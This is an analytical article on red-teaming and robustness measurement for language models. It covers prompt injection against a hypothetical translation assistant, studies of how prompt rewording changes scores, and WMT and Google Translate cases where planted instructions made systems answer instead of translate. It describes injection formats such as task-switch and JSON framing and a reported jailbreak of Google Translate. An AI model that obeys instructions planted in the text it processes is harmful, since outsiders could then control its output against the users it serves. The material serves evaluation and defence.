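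Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because developers can only make the confusion rarer. He is wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether. He is also wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

He advises using ordinary program code to limit what the system can do after an attack succeeds. One rule, which he takes from a discussion between two developers, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. In the lamp shop, an assistant reading a customer's delivery note should then have access only to that customer's orders. He also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed. If the owner can't accept the remaining risk, a language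 model may be the wrong technology for the job.

The history of SQL injection makes him pessimistic about what will happen otherwise. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins. Companies are now adding language models to applications while similarly ignorant of the risks.

OWASP now gives much the same advice. Its 2026 document tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and recommends building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. OWASP ranks prompt injection as the leading vulnerability but tells developers to assume they can't eliminate it.

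If David C is right, the 60 failures are unsurprising, and the important finding is that the assistant had access to a code it could reveal. A tester who agreed would probably spend less time trying new wordings of a delivery note and more time listing everything the assistant can read, send or change.

This approach works less well when the model's text itself causes the harm. In David C's own example of the recruiter, the model can do damage without any tools, because an undeserved score is enough to get the candidate an interview. Similarly, if a planted sentence makes the lamp shop's assistant leave the complaint about the broken lamp out of its translation, the staff won't know about it, and limiting the assistant's privileges won't prevent that. The staff can't check the translation because none of them read German, which is why the shop bought the assistant.

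### A count of what?

All the other groups compare failure rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They ask readers to imagine a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures are beyond dispute as a description of the patients in the trial. But the claim that the new treatment is better also concerns patients who weren't in the trial, and it assumes that three-year survival is a good measure of "better".

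According to Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers who compare attack success rates often make the equivalent of comparing three-year survival on one medical treatment with two-year survival on another. They propose that researchers first define what each rate estimates by stating what counts as a success, which harmful goals the attacker might have and how common each is, and what the attacker knows and can do. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate and if each test measures its quantity accurately.

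A definition of an unsafe response can be precise and still be useless for measuring safety. For example, one could define an unsafe response as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

The lamp shop's results give four correct failure rates, depending on the definition. The assistant failed in 6% of all responses, but in 60% of those where the tester had planted an instruction in the delivery note. It failed at least once on 80% of the delivery-note wordings and in 10% of the families. The 6% also depends on the tester's decision to write ten families, only one of which used delivery notes. If five of the ten had used delivery notes and been equally effective, the figure would have been 30% for the same assistant.

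A security tester might reply that attackers don't choose their methods at random, so there is no population to sample from. This is a fair objection to the 6%, but it doesn't defeat the general argument, because the tester can still estimate the chance of success for a specified attacker, such as one who knows the best of these ten methods and can try it 300 times. The tester only has to state in the report that the estimate is for that attacker.

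Chouldechova and her co-authors accept that much red teaming isn't meant to measure anything. A single example can serve as an "existence proof" that a system can misbehave, and it can reveal a problem nobody had thought of. Their criticism therefore doesn't apply to the lamp shop's finding, but it would apply if the shop claimed that its assistant was safer than a competitor's because the competitor's tester had reported 9%.

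### Where the views disagree

Robustness researchers think the effect of harmless rewording on a model's output is central, because every user and developer words prompts differently. A security tester would normally leave it out of a report, since an attacker gains nothing when a translation gets slightly worse. How much it matters depends largely on the size of the effect in current models.

When a translation system answers the question about crows instead of translating it, a security tester sees a successful injection, David C would see the missing boundary, and a robustness researcher might see only a bad translation. One way to choose between these readings is to check whether the system also mishandles questions and commands that nobody planted.

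A security tester wants to know whether an attacker will eventually get through, while a robustness researcher wants to know how often a typical user will have trouble. Chouldechova and her co-authors would accept a success rate that measures either, as long as the person reporting it doesn't use it to draw conclusions about the other.

**Do results carry over to the product?** Penetration testers examine the product itself, whereas robustness benchmarks usually test a model on its own. At DEF CON, the results depended partly on how the organisers had connected the filter to the model. If David C is right, every product inherits the model's confusability, but the possible damage depends on what each product allows the model to do.

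**Can anyone score the severity?** An owner with 30 findings needs to know which to fix first, and security testers usually answer with a score from a scheme such as CVSS. A failure is harder to score when it happens in 60% of attempts and its root cause is in every language model. David C's reasoning suggests rating the worst thing an attacker could do with the assistant's access. For the lamp shop, that would be obtaining some discounts, but the same weakness would be far more serious in an assistant that can issue refunds.

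## How much harmless rewording changes the answer

A developer at the lamp shop might tidy up the translation assistant's template, or leave a typo in it, without meaning to change what it asks for. If the translations then got much worse, the shop would have a serious problem even without an attacker. Early measurements suggested that this happens often, but later ones suggest that much of the apparent damage came from how researchers scored the answers.

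### The PromptRobust experiment

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues ran PromptRobust on models that are now several generations old. They changed only the instruction, not the text the model had to work on. Their 13 datasets included film reviews to label as positive or negative, pairs of sentences to compare, general knowledge questions, mathematics problems and two translation sets.

The researchers changed the instructions at four levels. At the character level, two programs introduced typos, such as "iestructor" for "instructor". At the word level, two others replaced words with supposed synonyms. At the sentence level, the researchers added either a random ten-character string or an irrelevant clause such as "and true is true". At the level of meaning, they had GPT-4 write the instruction in six other languages and used Google's translator to turn it back into English, which imitates the phrasing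 of people from different countries.

The total of 4,788 altered prompts is 84 for each of 57 combinations of model and dataset. The 84 come from making seven kinds of change to each dataset's 12 instructions. There were three instructions of each of four types, which differed in whether the instruction described a task or gave the model a role, and in whether it came with three worked examples. Five models and 13 datasets would give 65 combinations, but eight drop out because Vicuna and Llama 2 produced meaningless output on four of the datasets, including both translation sets. (The sum printed in the paper has a stray factor of three and would come to 3,444.) A sixth model, GPT-4, isn't in the count because it only received prompts that the programs had already made for ChatGPT.

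To compare such different tasks, Zhu and colleagues defined the performance drop rate:

$$\mathrm{PDR}=1-\frac{\sum_{(x,y)} M\big(f([A(P),x]),\,y\big)}{\sum_{(x,y)} M\big(f([P,x]),\,y\big)}$$

$P$ is the original instruction, $A(P)$ is the altered one, $x$ is a text to work on and $y$ is the right answer. The model is $f$, and $M$ is the score for one answer, which is 1 or 0 in classification and BLEU in translation. The formula is one minus the ratio of the new score to the old one. If BLEU falls from 30 to 27, the drop rate is $1-27/30=0.10$. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, it is $1-60/90\approx0.33$. A negative value means the altered instruction worked better.

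Vicuna's average drop rate over all changes and datasets was 0.69, and Llama 2's was 0.51. ChatGPT averaged 0.18, Flan-T5 averaged 0.13, and GPT-4 and UL2, an open model from Google, each averaged 0.08. The table shows the average over models for each kind of change.

| Change to the instruction | Translation, TED talks | Translation, UN documents | Nine classification sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos (TextBugger) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
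| Typos (DeepWordBug) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 to 0.40 |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| Synonyms (BertAttack) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.33 to 0.52 |
| Random string added | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Irrelevant clause added | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Written in another language and translated back | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

Swapping words caused the largest loss overall. The paper's introduction puts the average loss at 39%, but the results table gives 0.31 for one program and 0.33 for the other. Plain averages of the 13 rows come to 0.34 and 0.35, so the table must weight the rows somehow. None of these figures matches the 39%, which may be left over from an earlier draft.

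Adding worked examples to the instructions helped, which is probably the most useful finding for a developer. On the UN documents, the drop rates were 0.17 and 0.15 for instructions without examples and 0.04 for those with three. On the TED talks, examples roughly halved the loss.

### What the drops measure

On the four models tested on both tasks, the average drop rate was 0.10 for translation and 0.11 for classification. The table shows a much larger drop for classification mostly because those figures include Vicuna and Llama 2, which had by far the largest losses, and the translation figures don't. PromptRobust therefore provides almost no evidence that a translation assistant is less affected by a reworded template than other applications are.

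The translation sets were also small, with 99 items from the UN and 100 from TED talks, split among English, French and German, or about 33 per language pair in each set. The models' BLEU scores were between 18 and 34 with the original instructions, so a drop rate of 0.10 means a loss of only two or three points. BLEU could fall by roughly that amount if every translation became slightly worse, or if ten out of 100 outputs were no longer translations. Only the second would be a serious problem for the lamp shop.

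Equal drop rates also mean different things for BLEU and accuracy. A model that guesses between "positive" and "negative" is right about half the time, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 50%, a drop rate of 0.44, can mean that it has stopped doing the task. In translation, an unrelated sentence gets a BLEU score close to zero, but BLEU can also fall when the new translation is just as good as the old one. A drop rate three times as high therefore doesn't show that one task is three times as fragile as another.

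Two design choices probably made the drops larger. The first is that Zhu and colleagues wrote ten instructions of each kind and altered only the three that scored best. Suppose all ten would score 80% in the long run, but one happens to score 84% on the test items. A harmless rewording of that instruction will tend to score 80%, which gives a drop rate of about 0.05. The choice is still defensible, since a sensible developer also uses the best instruction available.

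The other choice, to make typos and swap words with attack programs, matters more because these programs searched for the changes that hurt the model most. Producing one altered prompt took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. A careless typist makes an arbitrary mistake rather than the worst of many. Zhu and colleagues wanted to imitate ordinary users, and individual prompts do look like something a user might type, but the drop rates are a better guide to how badly an unlucky user could fare than to what usually happens.

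GPT-4's low drop rate of 0.08 can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 0.18, because GPT-4 received only prompts made against other models, which usually do less harm. With one of the word-swapping programs, Flan-T5 had a drop rate of 0.21 on prompts made against it and only 0.05 on prompts made against ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the use of such prompts may explain GPT-4's apparent robustness.

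Some of the rewordings changed the prompt's meaning. One told the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'" where the original said "choose". Five people checked a sample of 100 altered prompts against the originals and accepted at least 85% of them. Removing the rejected prompts lowered the average for word swaps only slightly, to 0.29 and 0.31, so those prompts don't explain the result.

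Vicuna's 0.69 is the most doubtful figure. Before the instructions were changed, Vicuna averaged only 21% on film reviews with two possible labels, where tossing a coin would give about 50%. This was probably because it often failed to give its answer in the form the scoring program expected, not because it misjudged most of the reviews. A low starting score also makes the drop rate erratic. On one set of prompts made against Flan-T5, Vicuna's average drop rate was −1.39, which corresponds to a score that more than doubles.

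The same difficulty can arise with better models on harder benchmarks. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, could carry out penetration tests themselves. The models averaged about 0.25 at choosing the next step of an attack and at writing the code for it. If a reworded prompt lowered such a score to 0.20, the drop rate would be 0.20, twice that of a BLEU score falling from 30 to 27, even though the model might have failed only a few more tasks.

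In a side experiment, Zhu and colleagues combined their altered instructions with film reviews that another team had altered. GPT-4 labelled 63.51% of these reviews correctly with the original instructions, but none with one set of word swaps in the instructions. Guessing would have got many right, so GPT-4 was presumably giving replies that the scoring program didn't accept as either label, similar to "None of the above choices", which Zhu and colleagues list among their examples of failure.

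### The model or the scoring

A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong because the model gave it in an unexpected form. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured sensitivity to wording comes from such scoring errors.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, made the strongest early case that the models themselves were at fault. They kept the words the same and varied only the layout of the prompt, such as the spacing, the capitals in a label like "Answer", the punctuation after it, and whether a list used letters or Roman numerals. With ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap they found with LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy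 from 4.3% to 82.6%.

Sclar and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The first checked whether the output began with the expected answer, which penalises a model for phrasing it differently. The second ignored the output and counted the permitted answer that the model gave the highest probability as its choice, so a model couldn't lose marks for wordiness. The spread in accuracy was smaller under the second method but didn't disappear. About 24% of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least five points under the first method, and 11% did so under the second.

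Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that both methods exaggerate the problem. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each set. They scored the answers by the usual rules, and again with a language model that saw the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

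The difference was large on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent. On a scale where 1 means the models finish in the same order with every template, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

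This directly challenges the second method of Sclar and colleagues. Comparing probabilities avoids the problem of chatty answers, but it may misidentify the model's choice. If a template leads a model to begin with "The correct option is", the probability of a bare "B" as its first word is weak evidence of which option it would eventually have chosen. Developers' instructions to chat models often have this effect, and users never see those probabilities.

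Mathematics was an exception that supports Hua and colleagues' explanation. Their rule-based scorer for competition problems could match equal expressions that were written differently, and it gave almost the same stability as the judge, with both at 0.96 on the ranking scale. Rule-based scoring can therefore work well if it accepts every correct form of an answer.

A lenient judge could have produced the steadier results by marking wrong answers as correct. To check this, people marked 12 responses to each of 50 questions from each dataset, and their verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. The averages had hidden how often rewording a question changed whether the answer was right. In the human marking, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, only 52% did.

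Hua and colleagues present the 73% as further evidence that wording has little effect. It is good evidence that wording rarely changes a model's average score, because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others, but much weaker evidence that a particular user will get the same answer after rewording a question. Rankings weren't always stable either. On GPQA Diamond, the four open models scored only 0.50 on the ranking scale even with the judge, and the figure reached 0.90 only when the comparison also included three stronger commercial models.

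The two papers also measure different things on different models. Sclar and colleagues mostly tested LLaMA 2 and Falcon, looked for the best and worst layouts, and reported the gap between them, which can only grow as a researcher tries more layouts. Hua and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and reported a standard deviation over 12 templates, which doesn't grow in that way. The choice of measure explains part of the contrast between 76 points and half a point, and newer models may also be less sensitive to rewording.

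Hua and colleagues' explanation fits the most extreme results well, including the film reviews on which GPT-4 scored zero. Their human check shows that the models are still sensitive to rewording, but less so. An output behind a scoring error can also be a real fault for a developer. A judge that looks only at meaning would approve a translation with a chatty preamble, even though the lamp shop's other software can't handle it.

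### Judges depend on wording too

When a model acts as the judge, it also works from a prompt, so rewording that prompt may change its scores. Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instructions essentially fixed while varying the templates of the models being judged. They tried two judges, which gave nearly identical scores, but they didn't study the effect of rewording the judge's instructions.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, cite this gap as a reason for their work. They gave 25 judge models 880 items, each with two wordings of the same request. One pair uses "factually correct" in one wording and "accurate" in the other to request a judgment of a statement, with the same two permitted answers. The judges also saw each wording twice, which shows how often they agree with themselves when nothing has changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues compare this rate with the rate of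 agreement across the two wordings, and attribute only the difference to wording.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the threshold set in advance as large enough to matter. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. This is unsurprising, because a slight change of opinion is more likely to turn a three into a four than a yes into a no.

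Bellibatlu and colleagues also had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark. One of its pairs reversed the meaning of the answers, which made consistent judges appear inconsistent and inflated the measured sensitivity of every judge. Anyone who tests rewordings can make the same mistake, so it is worth reading all the pairs before believing a large effect.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a much bigger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, five wordings of each instruction, with the temperature close to zero. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.89 across five runs of an identical prompt. It fell across the different wordings, to 0.24 in the paper's text or 0.40 in its table. Ten human annotators given the same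 wordings reached 0.80.

Some of the wordings aren't quite equivalent, though. A careful reader could find a response "understandable" but not "clear and easy to comprehend", as another version of the question puts it. Human raters gave the pairs an average score of 76 out of 100 for how closely they matched in the task they asked for. These differences can't fully explain the changed answers, since the annotators faced the same ambiguities and still agreed far more often.

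Agreement depended heavily on the type of task. When the judges checked whether an answer followed from a given text, average agreement was 0.69, and Kimi-K2.5 reached 0.90. For open-ended ratings of quality, the average was 0.28. Hua and colleagues' judge only compared a response with a known answer, which is close to the easier of these tasks. The newer papers therefore don't refute Hua and colleagues, but both suggest that their remedy would work less well for essays or summaries, which have no single correct answer.

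Subasic and colleagues say that the problem affects older and frontier models alike, but their evidence for the newest model they tried, GPT-5.1, is weak. They compared its scores with GPT-4o's and found that the two agreed well on objective tasks and poorly on summaries. This comparison doesn't measure how consistent GPT-5.1 is when someone rewords the request.

### Altered programs

Translating computer programs is a useful comparison with translating letters, because running the translated program shows whether it works. This test requires no reference translation, and a program that uses different words but does the same job passes.

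Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, tested this on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They altered the program to be translated rather than the instruction. Some alterations, such as replacing one kind of loop with another, kept the program's behaviour the same. They then used the share of translated programs that worked to calculate a figure of the same form as the performance drop rate.

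The six models lost less accuracy than older, specialised programs did. The clearest exception was Alibaba's Qwen3. Its translations from Python to Java worked for 55.8% of the original programs, and its drop rate of 0.383 implies that only about 34% worked after the changes. From Java to Python, it started at 88% and had no comparable trouble. Wu and colleagues traced the weakness to Qwen3 often failing to follow the layout that the testing software required, and giving it a few examples helped. Here too, what looked like poor understanding was partly a formatting problem, although a developer who needs to run a program still can't use one in the wrong layout.

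On a second set of programs, the six models' BLEU scores fell much further, by 26% to 72%, when Wu and colleagues rearranged the structure of the code or deleted parts of it. These drops are weak evidence about harmless rewording, because a faithful translation of a program with a part missing should also lack that part, and BLEU then penalizes it for differing from the reference translation. The drops were smaller on two other measures, one of them designed for code.

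For the lamp shop, the evidence suggests that a modern assistant's average quality will probably stay about the same after a sensible change to its template, but that individual letters may still come out differently. To check this, the shop could use the design of Bellibatlu and colleagues. It would translate 200 old letters twice with the old template and once with the new one, and have someone who reads German judge whether each translation reports the customer's complaint correctly. If the two runs with the old template get different verdicts on four letters, while the old and new templates differ on 14, then the new wording accounts for about ten. The new template might correct five of those ten and introduce errors in the other five. The average score would not change, but staff would receive incorrect versions of five complaints that the old template had translated correctly.

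## Translation systems that obey the text they should translate

In PromptRobust, rewording a translation instruction lowered BLEU by only two or three points on average. An instruction inside the source text can do much more damage, because the model may follow it instead of translating it.

Translation is a good task for studying this because everything in the source text is data. The owner of a mail assistant may want it to act on some messages and ignore others, and a tester and a developer can disagree about which ones. A translation system should translate all of its input, so answering the question about crows is a failure even if the answer is true. A tester can often spot this failure without reading German, because the output is a statement instead of a question.

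Models can also fail to translate properly when nobody has planted an instruction in the text. According to *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), language models may refuse to answer or add needless text around a translation, which distorts automatic scores. A useful test therefore has to distinguish an answer to the source text from a refusal, a translation with added text and a poor translation.

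### Model size and source language

*Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) uses a test built from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions written to check whether models answer truthfully. Sun and Miceli-Barone translated the questions into German, French, Romanian and Russian with mBART-50, a model trained only to translate, and removed the bad translations by hand. Each question had a clean version and an attacked version, which began with an instruction to answer the question instead of translating it.

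BLEU was a poor measure of whether a system had translated a question or answered it. For a question about which films Australia still bans for being offensive, a good translation that used slightly different words from the reference scored 23, while a false answer, that Australia bans no films for being offensive, scored 39 because it repeated more of the reference's wording. Sun and Miceli-Barone instead counted how many outputs ended in a question mark. This measure is crude. In one set of runs, Llama 2 did well on it by repeating the English question without translating it, which they noticed because its BLEU score was below 10.

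They were mainly interested in model size. Larger models usually do better, but a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which larger models do worse. Sun and Miceli-Barone write that these included simple jobs such as repeating or capitalising a sentence, where larger models were more likely to follow a planted instruction.

They found the same pattern in some of their tests of translation from English into German or French. With OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, the share of attacked questions that the models returned as questions peaked at the second or third smallest of four model sizes and then fell sharply. Their example is the question of why veins look blue. InstructGPT's smallest model wrote an English sentence about blood flow. The next translated the question and dropped the instruction, and the third produced a garbled German question. The largest,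 with 175 billion parameters, had enough skill to answer the question in fluent German instead of translating it, but wrongly blamed the blood's high oxygen content.

Two later OpenAI models, which Sun and Miceli-Barone list at the same size, translated the whole sentence, including the instruction. Training therefore mattered at least as much as size. Llama 2 got worse with size when its prompt contained no worked example, but a single example translation removed the trend. The chat version of Llama 2 got worse and then better as size increased. The T5 and Flan-T5 models showed no clear pattern, and one apparent collapse came from models that output only blank spaces. These results don't support a general rule that larger models obey planted instructions more often, and all the models are now several generations old.

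The language of the source text had a more consistent effect. On clean questions, 90.4% of outputs from German into English ended in a question mark, but only 73.1% from English into German did. With the planted instruction, the figures were 62.9% and 48.6%. Some of this gap may come from the choice of models, since Sun and Miceli-Barone tested T5 and Flan-T5 only on translation from English. But they tested the same models in both directions for Russian, and the gap on clean questions was just as large (90.3% and 70.8%).

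Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question distracts a model more in the language it knows best. This fits the clean results well but the attack results less well. The planted instruction lowered the score by 24.5 points when translating from English into German and by 27.5 points from German into English. Between English and French, the drop was about 19 points in both directions. Most of the disadvantage of English was therefore already present in the clean results.

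### The WMT 2024 test suite

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a competition for translation systems and lets outside researchers add tests. For the 2024 round, Miceli-Barone and Sun extended their earlier method to all of the competition's language pairs in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024). They sorted the systems into four groups. Nine were general-purpose language models, such as Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which the organisers ran with four worked examples in the prompt. Eleven were language models that competitors had tuned for translation. Sixteen had other or undisclosed designs, and four were anonymous commercial services on the web.

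Each TruthfulQA question came in six versions. The clean version was the question alone. The direct version began with a short instruction to answer the question instead of translating it.

The other four versions were meant to make the translation job look finished. They contained a short sentence, its translation and then a new request to answer a question, so that the application's real instruction might seem to apply only to the first sentence. One version contained nothing else, and another added an example question and its answer. The last two presented the same material in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, so that the system might mistake the attacker's fields for its own.

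The correct output was always a translation of everything, including the planted request, although JSON field names were supposed to stay in English. Miceli-Barone and Sun used several measures to check for this:

- The question mark test was the same as before.
- A "BLEU win" meant that an output was closer to the reference translation than to any of TruthfulQA's listed answers. A "chrF win" made the same comparison with a score based mainly on sequences of characters.
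- A language detector checked that the output was in the target language.
- A small version of GPT-4o labelled each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

The table gives the share of outputs that the GPT-4o judge classified as translations, then the share it classified as answers. If the two shares add up to less than one, the remaining outputs were neither.

| Version | General-purpose models | Models tuned for translation | Online services |
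|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question | 0.92 / 0.06 | 0.93 / 0.06 | 0.91 / 0.07 |
| Direct instruction | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.26 | 0.76 / 0.14 |
| Change of task | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.52 / 0.31 | 0.49 / 0.32 |
| Change of task with example | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.52 / 0.27 | 0.51 / 0.28 |
| Change of task in JSON | 0.67 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.10 | 0.78 / 0.06 |
| Change of task in JSON with example | 0.47 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.06 |

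A single added instruction roughly halved the share of the general-purpose models' outputs that were translations. The online services were least affected, and the tuned models fell in between. The remaining systems are harder to compare because the judge accepted only 62% of their outputs as translations even on questions without the added instruction.

Some near-total failures don't show up in the averages. When translating clean questions from English into Russian, Claude 3 had the highest score, a BLEU of 64. When given the direct instruction, it answered every question, according to the judge, and only 1% of its outputs ended in a question mark. Hardly any outputs were in Russian, so it had presumably answered in English.

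Llama 3's result depended heavily on the target language. The judge labelled 98% of Llama 3's outputs as answers when the target was Spanish, but only 14% when it was German. A shop that tested its assistant in only one language could badly misjudge how safe it was.

### Errors in the judging

The judge labelled about 6% of outputs on clean questions as answers. Most of these labels are probably errors, rather than evidence that systems sometimes answer plain questions unprompted, as the older models did. ONLINE-A, one of the commercial services, ended 99.8% of its clean Russian outputs with a question mark, yet the judge labelled 4.2% of them as answers. At least 4% of these outputs must therefore have ended in a question mark and still been labelled answers. The judge found no answers among the same service's clean German outputs, so the error seems to depend on the language.

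A simple correction is to subtract this floor from the direct-instruction results. That leaves answer rates of about 40% for general-purpose models, 20% for tuned models and 7% for online services. This assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on attacked inputs, which is doubtful.

The question mark test gives quite different figures. Under the direct instruction, only 5% of the tuned models' outputs lacked a final question mark, compared with 38% for the general-purpose models and 6% for the online services. If the judge was right that 26% of the tuned models' outputs were answers, at least 21% were answers that ended in a question mark, which is hard to believe. The general-purpose models are clearly the worst by either measure, but the tuned models may have been about as resistant as the online services.

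The question mark test can reject correct translations. According to the judge, ONLINE-B correctly translated almost every directly attacked question into German, but only 24.5% of its outputs ended in a question mark. A translator can reasonably combine "tell me why" and a question into one German sentence that ends with a full stop. BLEU wins can also miss correct translations. On clean questions into Japanese, no system had a BLEU win more than 15% of the time, although the judge accepted over 90% of nearly every system's outputs as translations. This is probably because BLEU compares words and Japanese doesn't put spaces between them.

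The judge did worst on the changes of task. When the input included the worked example, ONLINE-A's Russian output matched the reference almost word for word, with a BLEU of 83, yet the judge labelled none of it as translation and 78% as answers. For the same kind of input translated into German, it labelled 86% of ONLINE-A's output as translation. The judge may have counted the translated example as the system's own answer, because a faithful translation of this input includes the attacker's example question and answer.

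The judge also seems to have mislabelled outputs from CycleL, a weak system that wasn't a tuned language model. CycleL's clean German outputs were so poor that the judge accepted only 45% as translations, though it called none of them answers. Given a change of task without an example, the judge counted 59% of the questions as answered, but nearly all those outputs ended in a question mark and were closer to the reference translation than to any answer. Miceli-Barone and Sun take the high answer rates for these formats to mean that the systems turned towards answering, though they acknowledge that even the GPT-4 judge makes mistakes and that they did no human evaluation for reasons of time and cost. The table's rows for a change of task are weak evidence of such a shift, and the results for the direct instruction are safer to rely on.

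A version of GPT-4o also wrote the reference translations, but this is less of a worry. For the format they describe in full, Miceli-Barone and Sun put a translated question into a translated template, so GPT-4o didn't have to translate the attack itself. It could still have favoured outputs worded like its own, but any such effect was too small to put GPT-4 ahead of Claude 3 in Russian.

Miceli-Barone and Sun also report that systems with higher BLEU on clean questions tended to resist attacks better. The link is weak, with clean BLEU accounting for about 14% of the variation in average attack score ($R^2 = 0.14$). On the fitted line, a system scoring 30 BLEU points higher has an attack score only about 0.05 lower.

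Even that may be weak evidence of obedience. The attack score averages all the measures meant to indicate an answer, and it was already 0.27 without any attack. For the online services, it fell from 0.26 on clean questions to 0.20 under the direct instruction, which would mean that the attack made them safer. CycleL's clean Russian output, which was barely a translation, got a better (lower) attack score than GPT-4's, probably because gibberish resembles an answer even less than a good translation does.

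The score can also be misleading about which attack works best. By this score, the JSON format with an example is the most successful attack on GPT-4 when it translates into Russian, but the judge classed only 1.5% of those outputs as answers, compared with 78.5% under the direct instruction. Nearly all of GPT-4's JSON outputs ended in a question mark, but few were in Russian, so the model may have copied the English text.

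**Attacks in another language.** Miceli-Barone and Sun tried each attack in both the source language and English for two language pairs, Czech into Ukrainian and Japanese into Chinese. Under the direct instruction, the general-purpose models translated English attacks 38 percentage points more often than source-language attacks and answered them 23 points less often. This is the opposite of what would be expected if English were the most distracting language. The tuned models and the online services, however, answered English attacks more often, by 16 and 17 points respectively.

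Unlike the earlier study, this comparison keeps the target language the same, but English is unusual input for a system that expects Czech. In the other formats, much of the online services' loss with English came from output in the wrong language. Together, the two studies don't establish that English makes a planted instruction more effective.

### Google Translate in February 2026

The online services in the 2024 suite resisted the direct instruction well, but a provider can replace the model behind a service at any time. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that Google switched Translate to its Gemini models in December 2025. Users soon found that the new version sometimes answered questions.

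The Tumblr user Argumate posted the first screenshots. The input was a question in Chinese, with an English note on the next line asking the translator to answer the question in brackets. Google Translate returned the question in English, followed by an answer. When asked what it was, it answered that it was a large language model trained by Google.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), describes a 7 February attempt to repeat this. All of Argumate's tests worked again except one about Google's founders. A question about whether the system was conscious got an answer about half the time. The effect also appeared with questions in Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French, and with simple sums and a question about the capital of France.

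The trick worked only if the note was in English and on its own line, and it failed when translating from English into another language. Notes in French, German or Japanese were just translated. Rewording the English note also broke the effect, which the post's author couldn't explain. By contrast, 16 of 20 wordings worked in the lamp shop's delivery notes. A filter that blocked that one sentence might have stopped the known trick, but it wouldn't have fixed the underlying cause.

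Other people had mixed results. One commenter had to switch on automatic language detection, while another failed both with and without it on 10 February. A third got an answer on a desktop browser, but when the browser identified itself as a phone, Google Translate returned the English note unchanged.

If the trick works half the time, three tries in a row will fail by chance one time in eight, so a few reports of failure are weak evidence. But the difference between desktop and phone suggests that people were reaching different models. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that the behaviour appeared only in the new Advanced mode and that switching to Classic mode avoided it. The failed replications therefore don't show that the first reports were wrong, but they make it impossible to estimate how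 many users the fault affected. Nobody outside Google could say which model any tester had reached.

The answers attracted attention because the system said in some of them that it was conscious and, in a commenter's test, that it was suffering. The LessWrong author took this as the model's default behaviour without the usual chatbot training. Another commenter objected that the model seemed to be making up sample answers. It had also claimed to be a teacher, and had answered a question about its hair colour with a blank to fill in. The objection is convincing, and the replies are much better evidence that the model followed an instruction than of anything about its inner life.

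The Decoder also describes screenshots from a well-known jailbreaker on X showing the same technique producing instructions for making drugs and malware. These claims rest on the screenshots alone, and the service behaved differently for different people.

Google had not commented by 9 February, according to Android Authority. Google's bug bounty rules excluded prompt injection, which the LessWrong author gave as a reason for not reporting the fault. Google's help page *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* nevertheless lists prompt injection among the security threats to generative AI and warns that attackers may plant it in content they share with a user.

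### Poor translation, confusion or a security flaw

If a translation system answers a question instead of translating it, this could mean that it translates badly, that it is performing the wrong task, or that an outsider can control its output. These explanations can overlap. For example, a model may follow requests in a letter because it processes the letter's text as instructions, which is a security flaw if the letter's writer can use it against the reader.

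Poor translation skill explains some lower scores. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) placed long passages about a country's culture before small translation exercises and found that passages in a language less familiar to the model reduced accuracy. So extra text can make a translation worse even when the model doesn't obey it.

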